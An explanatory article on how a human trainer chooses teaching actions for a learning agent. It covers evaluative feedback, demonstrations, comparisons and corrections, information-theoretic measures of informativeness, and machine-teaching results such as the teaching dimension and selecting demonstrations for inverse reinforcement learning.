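# How a human trainer chooses the most useful thing to teach a learning agent next

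## What does a trainer have to decide at each step?

Interactive reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a person teaches a program or robot while it learns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent (the learning program) improves by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards that a programmer wrote beforehand. In the interactive kind, a human trainer watches the agent and can praise a move, take over the controls to demonstrate the task, explain a rule, make the task easier, or leave the agent alone. When the learner is a robot, the field is called human-interactive robot learning, which Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025) set out to define in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*. Because the trainer's attention is limited and the agent keeps changing, the trainer has to keep working out which of these options would help most now.

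### A robot in a small grid

*Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) uses a small task in which a simulated cleaning robot moves around a room of eight by eight tiles. Some tiles hold vases, which the robot should avoid, two hold patches of dirt, and one is the exit. The robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a dirt patch, which then disappears, and 1 for reaching the exit. Participants in the study only watched recordings. Suppose instead that a trainer at the keyboard can intervene, and that the robot can move one tile up, down, left or right.

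A *state* is everything about the present situation that matters for choosing well. Here it consists of the robot's tile and which dirt patches remain, so there are at most 64 × 4 = 256 states. An *action* is one of the four moves. The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for which action to take in each state. The *reward function* $R(s,a)$ gives the numerical reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so early rewards count for more than late ones.

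The *Q-value* of an action is its long-run return, meaning what the agent can expect to collect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $V^\pi(s')$ is the return the agent can expect from there. Suppose the robot is on a tile with dirt one move to the left and the exit two moves to the right, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the policy after the first move is to head straight for the exit. Moving right is worth 0.9, because the reward of 1 for the exit comes one step later. Moving left is worth 1 for the dirt plus $0.9^3$ for the exit, which is then three moves away, or about 1.73 in total. An agent with the correct Q-values for the best policy could act perfectly by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

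The robot begins without them. It uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates and adjusts one entry after each move. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, give the rule. Once action $a$ in state $s$ has earned a reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, the agent works out an error:

$$\delta=\Big(r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b)\Big)-Q(s,a)$$

The error $\delta$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next move, minus the value the agent expected. The agent adds $\alpha\delta$ to its table entry for $Q(s,a)$, where the learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error to correct. If every entry starts at zero, the first arrival at the exit changes only the entry for the last move. The move before that gains value on a later visit, and so on backwards through the room. Hilpert and colleagues let their robot run for 10,000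 episodes (attempts at the task), and a trainer is meant to reduce that number.

### What the trainer can do

Evaluative feedback takes the least effort of any teaching action. The trainer gives a number, a key press or a spoken "good" for something the agent has just done. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that people can judge tasks they could never perform themselves, such as piloting a helicopter. But this feedback gives the agent little information. If exactly one of four moves is right, the feedback identifies it only if the agent has just tried it; otherwise, three candidates remain.

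A correction implies that the agent's action was wrong and indicates a better one, and the trainer can give it without knowing the best action. *CueLearner* (2025) uses relative feedback, in which the trainer tells the agent only how to improve on what it did. This is more informative than a score and easier to give than a demonstration. It suits a robot arm ("further left") better than a grid with four moves, where the trainer could just as easily name the move.

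A trainer gives instruction before the agent acts. It can be a single command, a general rule such as "go round the vases", or a plain fact about the room, which Hilpert and colleagues class separately as information sharing. The agent can use any of these only if it has a way to add them to what it knows. The cleaning robot's knowledge consists of 1,024 numbers, one for each pair of state and action, so it can't use a map of the dirt unless a programmer has built a way to turn maps into changes to those numbers. Najar and Chetouani call this conversion operationalisation.

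In a demonstration the trainer performs the task, here by driving the robot. The agent can copy the trainer's action in each state, or it can try to infer the trainer's reward function from the behaviour, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R_w(s,a)=w^\top\phi(s,a)$. The features $\phi$ record what is present (an exit, a vase), and the unknown weights $w$ record how much each matters. The agent assumes that the trainer picks action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q_w(s,a))$, where a larger $\beta$ means a trainer who more reliably picks the better action. As $\beta$ grows without limit, each demonstrated action gives a set of inequalities, which require the action to be at least as good as every alternative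 under the true weights.

Suppose the exit is four moves straight ahead, with a vase on the second tile, and the trainer demonstrates a six-move route around the vase. If the exit has a weight of 1 and $\gamma$ is still 0.9, the detour earns $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. The straight path earns $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, plus 0.9 times the vase's weight. The detour is therefore better only if the vase's weight is about −0.15 or lower. The agent now knows that vases are bad, but weights of −0.2 and −100 fit the demonstration equally well, and repeating it will not show which is right. Larian and colleagues also treat corrections, emergency stops and comparisons between two trajectories as preferences for one course of behaviour over another, so these all yield inequalities of the same form.

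The trainer can also change the task instead of intervening in the agent's behaviour. If the Q-learning robot starts next to the exit, it can reach a reward on its first move. For an agent that infers rewards, the room determines what a demonstration can reveal. If no sensible route passes near a vase, the demonstration won't show that the trainer would avoid one. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous.

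A trainer may also choose to give no feedback, either to let the robot explore or to see whether it can manage alone. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent can take a lack of feedback as silent agreement. But some trainers reward good moves and ignore bad ones, so their silence means disapproval. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), the meaning varies with the trainer and even with the instructions the trainer received. The algorithms in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* therefore interpret silence based on the trainer's strategy.

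### An agent that predicts its trainer

The effect of a teaching action depends on how the agent uses it. TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, is a simple first example. A TAMER agent has no reward function. The method assumes that the trainer has an internal function $H(s,a)$, which gives the feedback that each action would receive in each state. The agent learns an estimate $\hat H$ of this function from examples, then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

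Suppose the cleaning robot worked this way, with a plain table for $\hat H$ and a step size of 0.5. On some tile it predicts 0.4 for moving right, 0.1 for moving up and less for the other two moves, so it moves right. The trainer presses the punishment key, worth −1. The error is −1 − 0.4 = −1.4, and adding half of it lowers the prediction for "right" to −0.3. On its next visit to the tile the robot moves up, so the punishment has made it explore. If the trainer had done nothing, the prediction would have stayed at 0.4 and the robot would have moved right again. Knox and Stone skip the update when the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may be distracted or may have left, satisfied with the result.

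Human trainers press a key slightly after the action they are judging. In Mountain Car, a test problem in which the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, Knox and Stone therefore spread the credit for each press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before it.

A TAMER agent acts only on its prediction of immediate praise, on the theory that an attentive trainer has already considered where a move leads, whereas a Q-learning agent adds up future reward. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the idea that a trainer's praise is not a reward in the ordinary sense the central theoretical contribution of work on human feedback. Many systems have still treated praise as reward. Najar and Chetouani distinguish four places where advice can enter an agent: the reward function, the value estimates, the policy, or the single decision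 at hand. When praise enters as reward, the Q-learning rule spreads its effect back to the value of every tile on the way to the praised move. In a tabular TAMER agent, the same keypress changes only the prediction for the praised move.

By their third game of Tetris, TAMER agents cleared about 66 lines per game, while the other methods that Knox and Stone listed had cleared five or fewer. Some of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, after thousands of games. Deep TAMER later replaced the simple model of the trainer with a deep neural network, so that agents could learn from raw pixels. The more recent GUIDE trains a model of the person's feedback that keeps supplying a training signal after the person has left. Knox and Stone had suspected from the start that trainers' standards shift during training. GUIDE's successor, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), addresses this problem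 by comparing scores only within a short window of time and learning from which behaviour scored higher.

### The decision written out

Let $k$ stand for whatever the agent has learned so far: a Q-table, an estimate $\hat H$, or a set of beliefs about the reward function. Let $U(k,u)$ be what it becomes after teaching action $u$, and $\pi_k$ the policy that follows from $k$. Write $J(\pi)$ for the return that a policy earns by the *true* reward function, and $c(u)$ for what the teaching action costs the trainer in time and effort. The trainer should choose

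$$u^*=\arg\max_u\;\big[\,J(\pi_{U(k,u)})-c(u)\,\big]$$

Maximising $J$ is the same as minimising *policy loss*, the shortfall from the best possible policy. Silence is one of the options. It costs nothing, and the agent may go on learning by itself in the meantime, so praise is worth giving only if it gains more over silence than it costs. (The formula looks one teaching action ahead. In a longer lesson an action can also earn its place by preparing for the next.)

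A trainer needs a target to use the formula, because the target determines $J$. Someone who does not know whether broken vases matter cannot say which policy is better. The trainer also needs a model of what the agent knows, $k$, because praising a move that the robot already makes reliably teaches it almost nothing.

The need for $U$, a model of how the agent updates, is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a trainer drives an untrained Q-learning robot along a six-move path to the exit, and the robot updates its table after each move. Five of the six entries stay at zero because each of those moves led to a tile that still had no value. If the program instead stored the path and processed it from the end backwards, all six entries would change. A trainer who assumes the robot has learned the path after one demonstration would be right only in the second case.

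Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) give an even simpler case in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*. A teacher wants a program to learn the slope of a line through the origin. Suppose the slope is 2. A program that uses ordinary least squares can learn it from one example, $x=1$ and $y=2$. A program that uses ridge regression, which pulls estimates toward zero, learns a slope of 1 from the same example when the strength of the pull is 1. To teach that program a slope of 2 with one example at $x=1$, the teacher has to show it $y=4$, a point that is not on the line.

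A human trainer cannot observe $k$ and $U$ directly and has to guess them from the agent's behaviour, so the formula becomes an average over guesses. *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023) describes a teacher program that does this. Its learner must find the matching key for a door of one particular colour and open that door, in a grid of 33 by 33 cells. Some learners see the whole grid, and others see only a patch of three by three or five by five cells in front of them. The teacher is not told the colour or the range of sight. It observes the learner in a smaller room and updates its beliefs about both by Bayes' rule. It then simulates how each possible learner would perform after each available demonstration, and picks the demonstration with the highest average reward minus a penalty that rises with length.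 Showing every key and door would inform any learner, but the demonstration would be so long that the penalty would be too large.

When the teacher program watched a full episode and had the exact rule by which learners act, its choices for short-sighted learners were statistically indistinguishable from those of a teacher with complete information. In a harder version, it saw only ten moves and assumed only that learners head efficiently for their goals. Its demonstrations were then almost useless for learners with the narrowest view, and it did worse than a teacher that ignored the individual learner and gave the demonstration that was best on average. A trainer with a poor model of the agent can therefore do worse than one with no model, which is one reason to ask how good people's models are.

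### Who chooses the lesson

*Machine teaching* studies the simplest form of this problem, in which the teacher knows the answer and how the learner learns, and selects the data. Zhu and colleagues write it as minimising the teacher's dissatisfaction with what the learner ends up learning, plus a weight times the effort of providing the examples. This is the trainer's decision above with the signs reversed. In *active learning*, the agent selects the data by asking questions, without knowing the answer.

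In a standard illustration, a learner must locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. Numbers below the threshold are labelled "no", and the rest are labelled "yes". The learner needs on the order of 1,000 labelled numbers if they are chosen at random. An active learner asks for the label of the midpoint, discards the half that can't contain the threshold, and repeats, finishing in about 10 questions. A teacher who knows the threshold needs to give only two examples, a "no" just below it and a "yes" just above it, even if the required precision is a millionth.

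The difference between 10 and 2 shows how much the trainer's knowledge helps when the trainer uses it perfectly. In the cleaning task, the trainer knows that vases matter and can set up the one situation that shows this, which the robot might never ask about. But the robot can read its own table and ask about the tile where two moves look equally good, while the trainer can only infer which tile that is.

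Many real systems divide the choice between the learner and the trainer. Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, describes programs that learn to outline objects in images. The program proposes which view to inspect, and the person decides where in it to mark a mistake. Peltola, Çelikok and Daee (2018), in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, studied a teacher with even less freedom, who knows the target but can only answer questions that the learner picks. They treat the teacher's task as a decision process that includes a model of the learner, so that the teacher can plan how each answer will affect later questions. When the number of questions is limited, true answers are not always the ones that teach best.

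## What makes one teaching action more informative than another?

The trainer's formula scores a teaching action by the policy it leads to. Much research on reward learning instead scores it by how it changes the agent's beliefs. To define such scores, suppose the agent has candidate reward functions $\theta$ and gives each a probability $P(\theta)$. When feedback $y$ arrives, the agent applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each probability by the likelihood $P(y\mid\theta)$ and rescaling the results so they sum to 1. The likelihood is the chance that the trainer would give this feedback if $\theta$ were the true reward function.

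### Four measures

The simplest measure is the number of hypotheses that the feedback eliminates by reducing their probability to zero. If the hypotheses are continuous weights, a volume replaces the count. Larian and colleagues measure ambiguity as the volume of the set of weights that satisfy every inequality the feedback has produced so far.

Another measure is how much the action reduces entropy, $H(P)=-\sum_\theta P(\theta)\log_2 P(\theta)$, which is the agent's uncertainty in bits. Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain, 1 when two candidates are equally likely, and about 1.58 when three are.

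Two other measures of informativeness are the probability the agent ends up assigning to the true reward function and the drop in policy loss.

An agent can work out eliminated hypotheses and entropy from its own beliefs. The probability of the truth and the policy loss depend on the true reward function, which only the trainer knows. This is why agents that choose their own questions usually maximise *expected information gain*, the fall in entropy averaged over the answers the trainer might give:

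$$\sum_y P(y)\,\big[H(P(\theta))-H(P(\theta\mid y))\big]$$

A trainer who knows the answer can do better than this average, but has to decide which measure to care about.

### Two demonstrations and three reward functions

Suppose the agent considers reward functions A, B and C equally likely, and A is true. The trainer can give one of two demonstrations. Demonstration 1 has likelihood 0.5 under A, 0.5 under B and 0 under C. Demonstration 2 has likelihood 0.4 under A and 0.1 under each of the others. By Bayes' rule, the agent's beliefs in A, B and C become 1/2, 1/2 and 0 after demonstration 1, or 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 after demonstration 2.

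| | Before | After demonstration 1 | After demonstration 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions eliminated | – | 1 | 0 |
| Entropy | 1.58 bits | 1 bit | 1.25 bits |
| Probability of A | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Demonstration 1 is better by elimination and entropy, but demonstration 2 gives the truth a higher probability. Demonstration 1 rules out C but is equally likely under A and B, so it doesn't help the agent choose between them. Demonstration 2 is four times as likely under A as under either rival, but it excludes neither. Entropy also doesn't depend on which candidate the agent is becoming sure of. If a mistake by the trainer left the agent confident in the wrong candidate, with beliefs of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the entropy would be only 0.92 bits, lower than after either demonstration.

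Policy loss depends on what the candidates represent. In the earlier example, the exit is four moves straight ahead and a vase stands on the second tile. Suppose the penalty for driving over a vase is 1 under A, 100 under B and 0 under C. The best policy is then the detour under both A and B, and the straight path under C. In demonstration 1, the trainer passes the vase on the left. A trainer who makes no errors does this half the time if vases matter and never if they don't, which gives the likelihoods above.

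Under the true reward function, A, the straight path earns about 0.76 less than the detour. Suppose the agent draws one reward function at random according to its beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before any demonstration, it goes straight a third of the time, so its expected policy loss is about 0.25. Demonstration 2 halves this to 0.13. Demonstration 1 reduces it to zero, although the agent still can't tell whether the vase penalty is 1 or 100.

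This result depends on how the agent turns beliefs into actions. An agent that maximises its average reward over all three candidates would use an average vase penalty of about 34, so it would take the detour before the trainer had shown it anything. Neither demonstration would then reduce its loss.

The result also depends on where the agent will work. Suppose a vase blocks the only way to two patches of dirt and the exit. The trip is worthwhile under A and C but not under B. An agent that draws a reward function at random would wrongly stay put half the time after demonstration 1, but only one time in six after demonstration 2. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that two reward functions have the same best policies in every possible task only if they differ by the same constant in every state. A and B differ only on tiles with vases, so their best policies must differ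 in some task.

An agent that chooses questions by entropy can therefore spend the trainer's time on differences that never affect its behaviour. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that a weight that matters for only a few trajectories (stretches of behaviour) adds as much to the entropy as one that matters everywhere. In their method, the designer chooses a test, such as how a reward function ranks trajectories in the place where the robot will work. Without needing the true reward, the method scores a question by how well pairs of reward functions, drawn from the beliefs the agent would have afterwards, agree on that test. Once all the remaining candidates agree, more questions have no value under this score, even if the weights are still uncertain. In experiments that included a simulated assistive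 robot and language data, the method beat information gain by up to 85% at learning rewards that carried over to new settings.

### Why expected praise teaches little

The same arithmetic applies to evaluative feedback. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a move is right, and the trainer never makes a mistake. The agent expects praise with probability 0.9 and punishment with probability 0.1. Feedback that settles whether the move is right carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the agent assigned to that feedback beforehand. Praise therefore carries 0.15 bits and punishment 3.3 bits. The average, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.47 bits.

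These figures measure how far the agent's beliefs move, which is called the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

$$D_{KL}=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid y)\,\log_2\frac{P(\theta\mid y)}{P(\theta)}$$

How far a single answer shifts the agent's beliefs can differ from how much it reduces entropy. Praise and punishment both leave the agent certain, so each removes 0.47 bits of entropy. But praise only raises the agent's confidence in what it already believed from 90% to 100%, while punishment overturns that belief. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) show in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that the two measures are equal when averaged over the possible answers.

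An honest trainer can punish only wrong moves, so they cannot convey the 3.3 bits of a punishment at will. But they can choose which moves to comment on, and a comment conveys the most information on average, 1 bit, when the agent assigns equal probability to the move being right or wrong.

Trainer errors lower all of these figures. Suppose the trainer presses the wrong key one time in ten, and the agent knows this. Praise then raises the agent's confidence from 90% to just under 99% and carries 0.10 bits, while punishment lowers it to 50% and carries 0.74 bits. The average falls from 0.47 to 0.21 bits. Punishment also raises the entropy from 0.47 bits to 1, because the agent was 90% sure and is now only 50% sure. In a grid with four moves, if the agent considers the other three equally likely to be correct, each now has a probability of one in six. An agent that always takes the most probable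 move would therefore repeat the punished one until it was punished again.

The amount of information a correction adds over praise or punishment depends on what the agent already knows. If the agent considers all four moves equally likely to be right, error-free praise or punishment of one move provides 0.81 bits on average, while naming the right move provides 2 bits. If the agent is 90% sure of one move and considers the other three equally likely, praise or punishment of that move provides 0.47 bits and naming the right move provides 0.63, so the extra effort of a correction gains much less.

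### Kinds of feedback compared query by query

A demonstration usually gives the most information per query, because each of its steps yields a set of inequalities, while a comparison of two trajectories yields only one. In a small grid world with two features, Larian and colleagues allowed five queries of each kind and measured the volume of weights that remained possible. Demonstrations left the smallest volume, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With 15 to 20 queries, comparisons did nearly as well as demonstrations, but corrections and emergency stops still left large regions of weights possible.

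With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the least ambiguity, because demonstrations show that the best route beats the others but never which of two poor routes is worse. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, found a similar pattern in eight grid worlds. Demonstrations gave a lot of information at first and then levelled off, while comparisons gave it more slowly but reached a higher total.

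Volume predicts policy loss poorly, however. Larian and colleagues also tested the learned rewards in a grid with lava, in rooms that the agent had not seen. When the program picked queries at random, emergency stops led to lower policy loss than comparisons, even though the stops had left the largest volume in the small grid. Most stops came just before the lava, which mattered most in this task, whereas the two random trajectories in a comparison seldom differed in whether they touched it.

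All of these rankings assume a trainer who makes no errors. Ghosal and colleagues varied the trainer's reliability $\beta$ in a ten-by-ten grid of tiles in four colours, with 1,000 candidate reward functions. For each kind of feedback, they calculated the expected information gain of the best available query. Demonstrations were more informative when the trainer was reliable, but comparisons were more informative when the trainer was erratic, even though the trainer was equally erratic at both. A demonstrator chooses among all possible routes, many of which reveal little about the reward, and an erratic one will often pick one of those. A well-chosen comparison offers only two routes, and the choice between them is informative about the reward.

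Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers made demonstrating hard with slippery controls. One version of the agent estimated each person's reliability from their feedback on the other four reward functions, and another assumed $\beta=1$ throughout. The first learned more accurately from demonstrations, and its advantage was particularly large when the agent could choose which kind of feedback to request. Estimating reliability made little difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the simulations, in which overestimating a trainer's reliability did more harm than underestimating it.

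These findings count against the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) proved that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse. The results are compatible because the proof concerns the order in which to use both kinds of feedback, while Ghosal and colleagues ask whether a demonstration is worth requesting at all.

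In *INQUIRE*, Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022) describe a program that decides before each query which kind of feedback to request. It calculates the expected information gain of the best demonstration, comparison, correction and yes-or-no verdict, and requests whichever scores highest. They tested it with an error-free simulated trainer on four tasks, including landing a spacecraft and arranging pizza toppings, with 20 queries each. In three tasks, the program requested one demonstration and then almost only comparisons. In the fourth, where demonstrations were unavailable, it requested corrections for the first 14 to 18 queries and then comparisons. Averaged over the tasks, it learned better than agents limited to one kind of feedback. Its lead was clearest when every query had to start from the same situation, because a second demonstration from the same start is almost a copy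 of the first.

In *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, Callaghan (2023) reports results from a follow-up on the pizza task, again with a simulated trainer and 20 queries. The score is the similarity between the agent's final arrangement and the trainer's ideal, averaged over ten sessions. Agents that learned from only one type of interaction scored 0.999 with demonstrations, 0.665 with comparisons, 0.432 with corrections and 0.186 with yes-or-no verdicts. An agent that could choose among all four also scored 0.999, so having the choice did not improve on demonstrations alone in this task.

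That result came from an agent whose reward function had the same form as the trainer's. When Callaghan gave the agent a different form, the score for demonstrations fell to 0.584 in one version and stayed at 0.997 in another. A mismatch made extra feedback harmful in Mehta and Losey's *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), where simulated trainers each gave one demonstration and then ten comparisons. One agent knew only two of the features that mattered, and it got worse as the comparisons accumulated because it attributed every answer to those two. A query that the agent calculates to be highly informative can therefore make what it learns less accurate.

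A query's content matters as well as its kind. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe that people teaching a robot attend to some features of a task and neglect others. Their robot targets its comparisons at the neglected features and explains to the person what to look at. In simulation, this targeting outperformed standard active learning by up to 30.8% when there were few queries. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective.

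The broadest comparison is *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* by Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025). In ten simulated tasks, mostly walking and driving, a program generated 10,000 examples of each of six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. A description gave the average reward for a cluster of similar situations. The researchers learned a reward function from each kind and trained new agents on it. The two descriptive kinds generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did better in the swimming task. Other kinds matched or beat ordinary comparisons, the standard choice in the field.

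The correlation between a learned reward function and the true one was a poor predictor of how well the resulting agent performed. In the task with a humanoid body, some reward functions that correlated weakly with the true one still trained agents to nearly expert level. In the task with a four-legged "ant", the correlation was high but the agents fell short. This is the same disagreement between beliefs and policy loss, at a much larger scale. Descriptions succeeded, but that result is harder to apply because the program calculated them from the true reward. A human trainer would have to judge the average worth of thousands of clusters, and the researchers acknowledge that such feedback is difficult to collect.

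### Counting effort instead of queries

The same number of queries can take the trainer very different amounts of work, because a demonstration may require a minute of careful steering and a verdict only one keypress. Fitzgerald and colleagues therefore assigned effort values of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a verdict. With these values, their program asked for many more verdicts, and on average it learned more per unit of effort than the agents it was compared with.

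The result depends on how the program uses the costs. It divides expected information by the *logarithm* of the cost, so it prefers a demonstration that carries more than about 1.9 times as many bits as a verdict. If it divided by the cost itself, the demonstration would need more than four times as many. The researchers also chose the costs as examples and had not measured them on people.

A trainer can sometimes give a more informative answer with little extra work. A choice between two trajectories carries at most 1 bit, and a rating on a ten-point scale at most 3.3 bits. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that graded comparisons, in which the trainer also indicates how much better one trajectory is, have outperformed plain ones. LEOPARD, the method in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), also accepts rankings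 of demonstrations, so the agent can learn even from a trainer's failed attempts. But finer scales leave more room for error. When Metz, Geiszl and colleagues added noise to their simulated feedback, reward functions learned from ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those learned from descriptions.

Few studies measure how much time people spend teaching. Some of the best concern image-outlining programs, which Sporring reviews, warning against treating the number of marks a person makes as a measure of effort. In one study, people taught a program called RootPainter either by correcting its mistakes or by labelling images densely, for the same length of time. Corrections gave slightly more accurate measurements on new images (an $R^2$ of 0.80 against 0.75), but the difference was not statistically significant, and the study's only two annotators were among its authors.

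In an older experiment, ten people taught a program called Crayons to recognise skin in images by painting examples and corrections. They needed three to four minutes on average with one learning algorithm and more than ten minutes with another. The kind of teaching action was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from how the algorithm used it.

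## Which demonstrations would an ideal trainer choose?

In machine teaching, the ideal trainer can work out the effect of every possible demonstration before giving one. No person can do this, but a program that already has the right answer sometimes can. The program's choices set a standard for judging both human trainers and agents that choose their own questions.

### The teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, studied the problem for rules that sort cases into "yes" and "no". A teacher shows labelled examples until only one rule from a known set of candidates fits them all. The *teaching dimension* of the set is the number of examples that a perfect teacher needs for the hardest rule in it:

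$$TD(C)=\max_{c\in C}\;\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}(c)}|T|$$

Here $C$ is the set of candidate rules, and $\mathcal{T}(c)$ contains every list of examples that fits rule $c$ and no other candidate. Suppose a robot may drive only inside some rectangle of tiles. The teacher can show two opposite corners as "yes" and one tile just outside each of the four sides as "no". No other rectangle fits these six examples, however large the room is.

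Some simple sets of rules are much harder to teach. Suppose that in a room of 64 tiles, either every tile is safe or exactly one is dangerous. If one is dangerous, the teacher only has to show that tile. To teach that every tile is safe, the teacher has to show all 64, because any tile left out might be the dangerous one. If the learner already knew that exactly one tile was dangerous, a single example would always be enough. The number of examples therefore depends heavily on what else the learner considers possible.

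Goldman and Kearns require the examples to work for every learner that picks a rule consistent with them. This prevents the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code, such as showing tile 17 first to mean "rule 17". The teacher also doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm, as long as the learner's rule fits the examples. The ridge regression program described earlier breaks this condition, because the line it learned did not pass through its only example.

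Each example eliminates some of the wrong rules, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together eliminate all of them. This is the *set cover* problem, which is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no algorithm to solve every case quickly. But a greedy teacher, who always picks the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong rules, needs at most a logarithmic factor more examples than the minimum.

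### How a demonstration narrows down the reward

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the corresponding problem for an agent that infers a reward function. The trainer looks for the smallest set of demonstrations $D$ that keeps policy loss within a limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_D |D|\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^{*\top}(\mu_{\pi^*}-\mu_{\hat\pi})\le\varepsilon,\qquad \hat w=\mathrm{IRL}(D)$$

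The true reward weights are $w^*$, and $\hat w$ are the weights the agent infers by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The policies $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ are optimal for $w^*$ and $\hat w$, respectively. The vector $\mu_\pi$ contains the expected discounted total of each feature under policy $\pi$. Multiplying it by the true weights gives the policy's expected return, so the left side of the constraint is the policy loss. The agent doesn't have to recover $w^*$ exactly, and it couldn't, because doubling every weight, for example, leaves its choices unchanged.

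As described earlier, a demonstrated action gives the agent one inequality for each rejected alternative. Written with feature counts, the inequality for choosing action $a$ over action $b$ in state $s$ is

$$w^\top\big(\mu^{(s,a)}-\mu^{(s,b)}\big)\ge 0$$

where $\mu^{(s,a)}$ counts the features that follow from taking $a$ and then continuing with the trainer's policy. Each inequality cuts the space of possible weights in half along a plane through the origin and discards one side. The weights that survive every cut form a wedge-shaped region.

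Brown and Niekum give an example with six cells in two rows of three. The goal is at the top left, the top middle cell is grey, and the rest are white. Each visit to a cell earns the weight of its colour, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. From the top right corner, the trainer avoids the grey cell by going down, left, left and up. The direct route crosses the grey cell and takes only two moves. Comparing the two gives

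$$w_{\text{white}}(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4)\;\ge\; w_{\text{white}}+\gamma w_{\text{grey}}+\gamma^2 w_{\text{white}}$$

which simplifies to $w_{\text{grey}}\le 2.54\,w_{\text{white}}$. The trainer could also have wasted a move by bumping into the wall. Rejecting that option shows that white cells have no positive value, so $w_{\text{white}}\le 0$. Together, the inequalities mean that a grey cell costs at least 2.54 times as much as a white one.

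If the trainer starts in the bottom middle cell instead, the routes through white and grey are equally long. Choosing the white route shows only that grey is no better than white, so the agent may conclude that they cost the same. It would then drive across the grey cell when placed in the top right corner. If the true costs are 1 for white and 4 for grey, that mistake lowers its return by about 1.3. Both demonstrations follow the trainer's policy perfectly and differ only in where they start.

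### Starting where the options nearly balance

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, use a road map to illustrate the choice of starting point. The trainer wants to teach an agent to prefer roads through green areas on the way to a target, and can begin at A, B or C. Starting at A and following the green road communicates this preference best. A demonstration from B reveals nothing, and one from C reveals only a preference about road length. A route that the trainer would take under every plausible reward function can't help the agent choose between them.

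The best starting points are those where the trainer only slightly prefers one route to another. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that a white tile costs 1 and a grey tile costs 4. To avoid one grey tile, the trainer will accept a detour that adds two white tiles, which shows the agent that grey costs at least 3, but will refuse one that adds four, which shows that grey costs at most 5. If the two detours instead added zero and ten tiles, the trainer would still accept the first and refuse the second, but the agent would learn only that grey costs between 1 and 11. The same principle applies to teaching a threshold with one example just below it and one just above.

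### Choosing demonstrations by volume

Cakmak and Lopes turned this idea into an algorithm that measures the agent's uncertainty by the volume of weights still possible. Calculating that volume exactly is hard, so the algorithm draws many random weight vectors from a cube and counts how many satisfy all the inequalities so far. For each possible starting state, it counts how many of the remaining vectors the trainer's best route from there would eliminate. It adds the demonstration that eliminates the most, then repeats until the remaining volume is small enough.

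A demonstration can never eliminate more weights late in the lesson than it would have eliminated earlier, because others may already have removed some of them. With such diminishing returns, greedily chosen demonstrations are guaranteed to remove at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the volume that the best set of the same size would remove. This is a weak guarantee about what the agent will have learned, because up to about 37% of the volume could remain even when the best set would remove nearly all of it.

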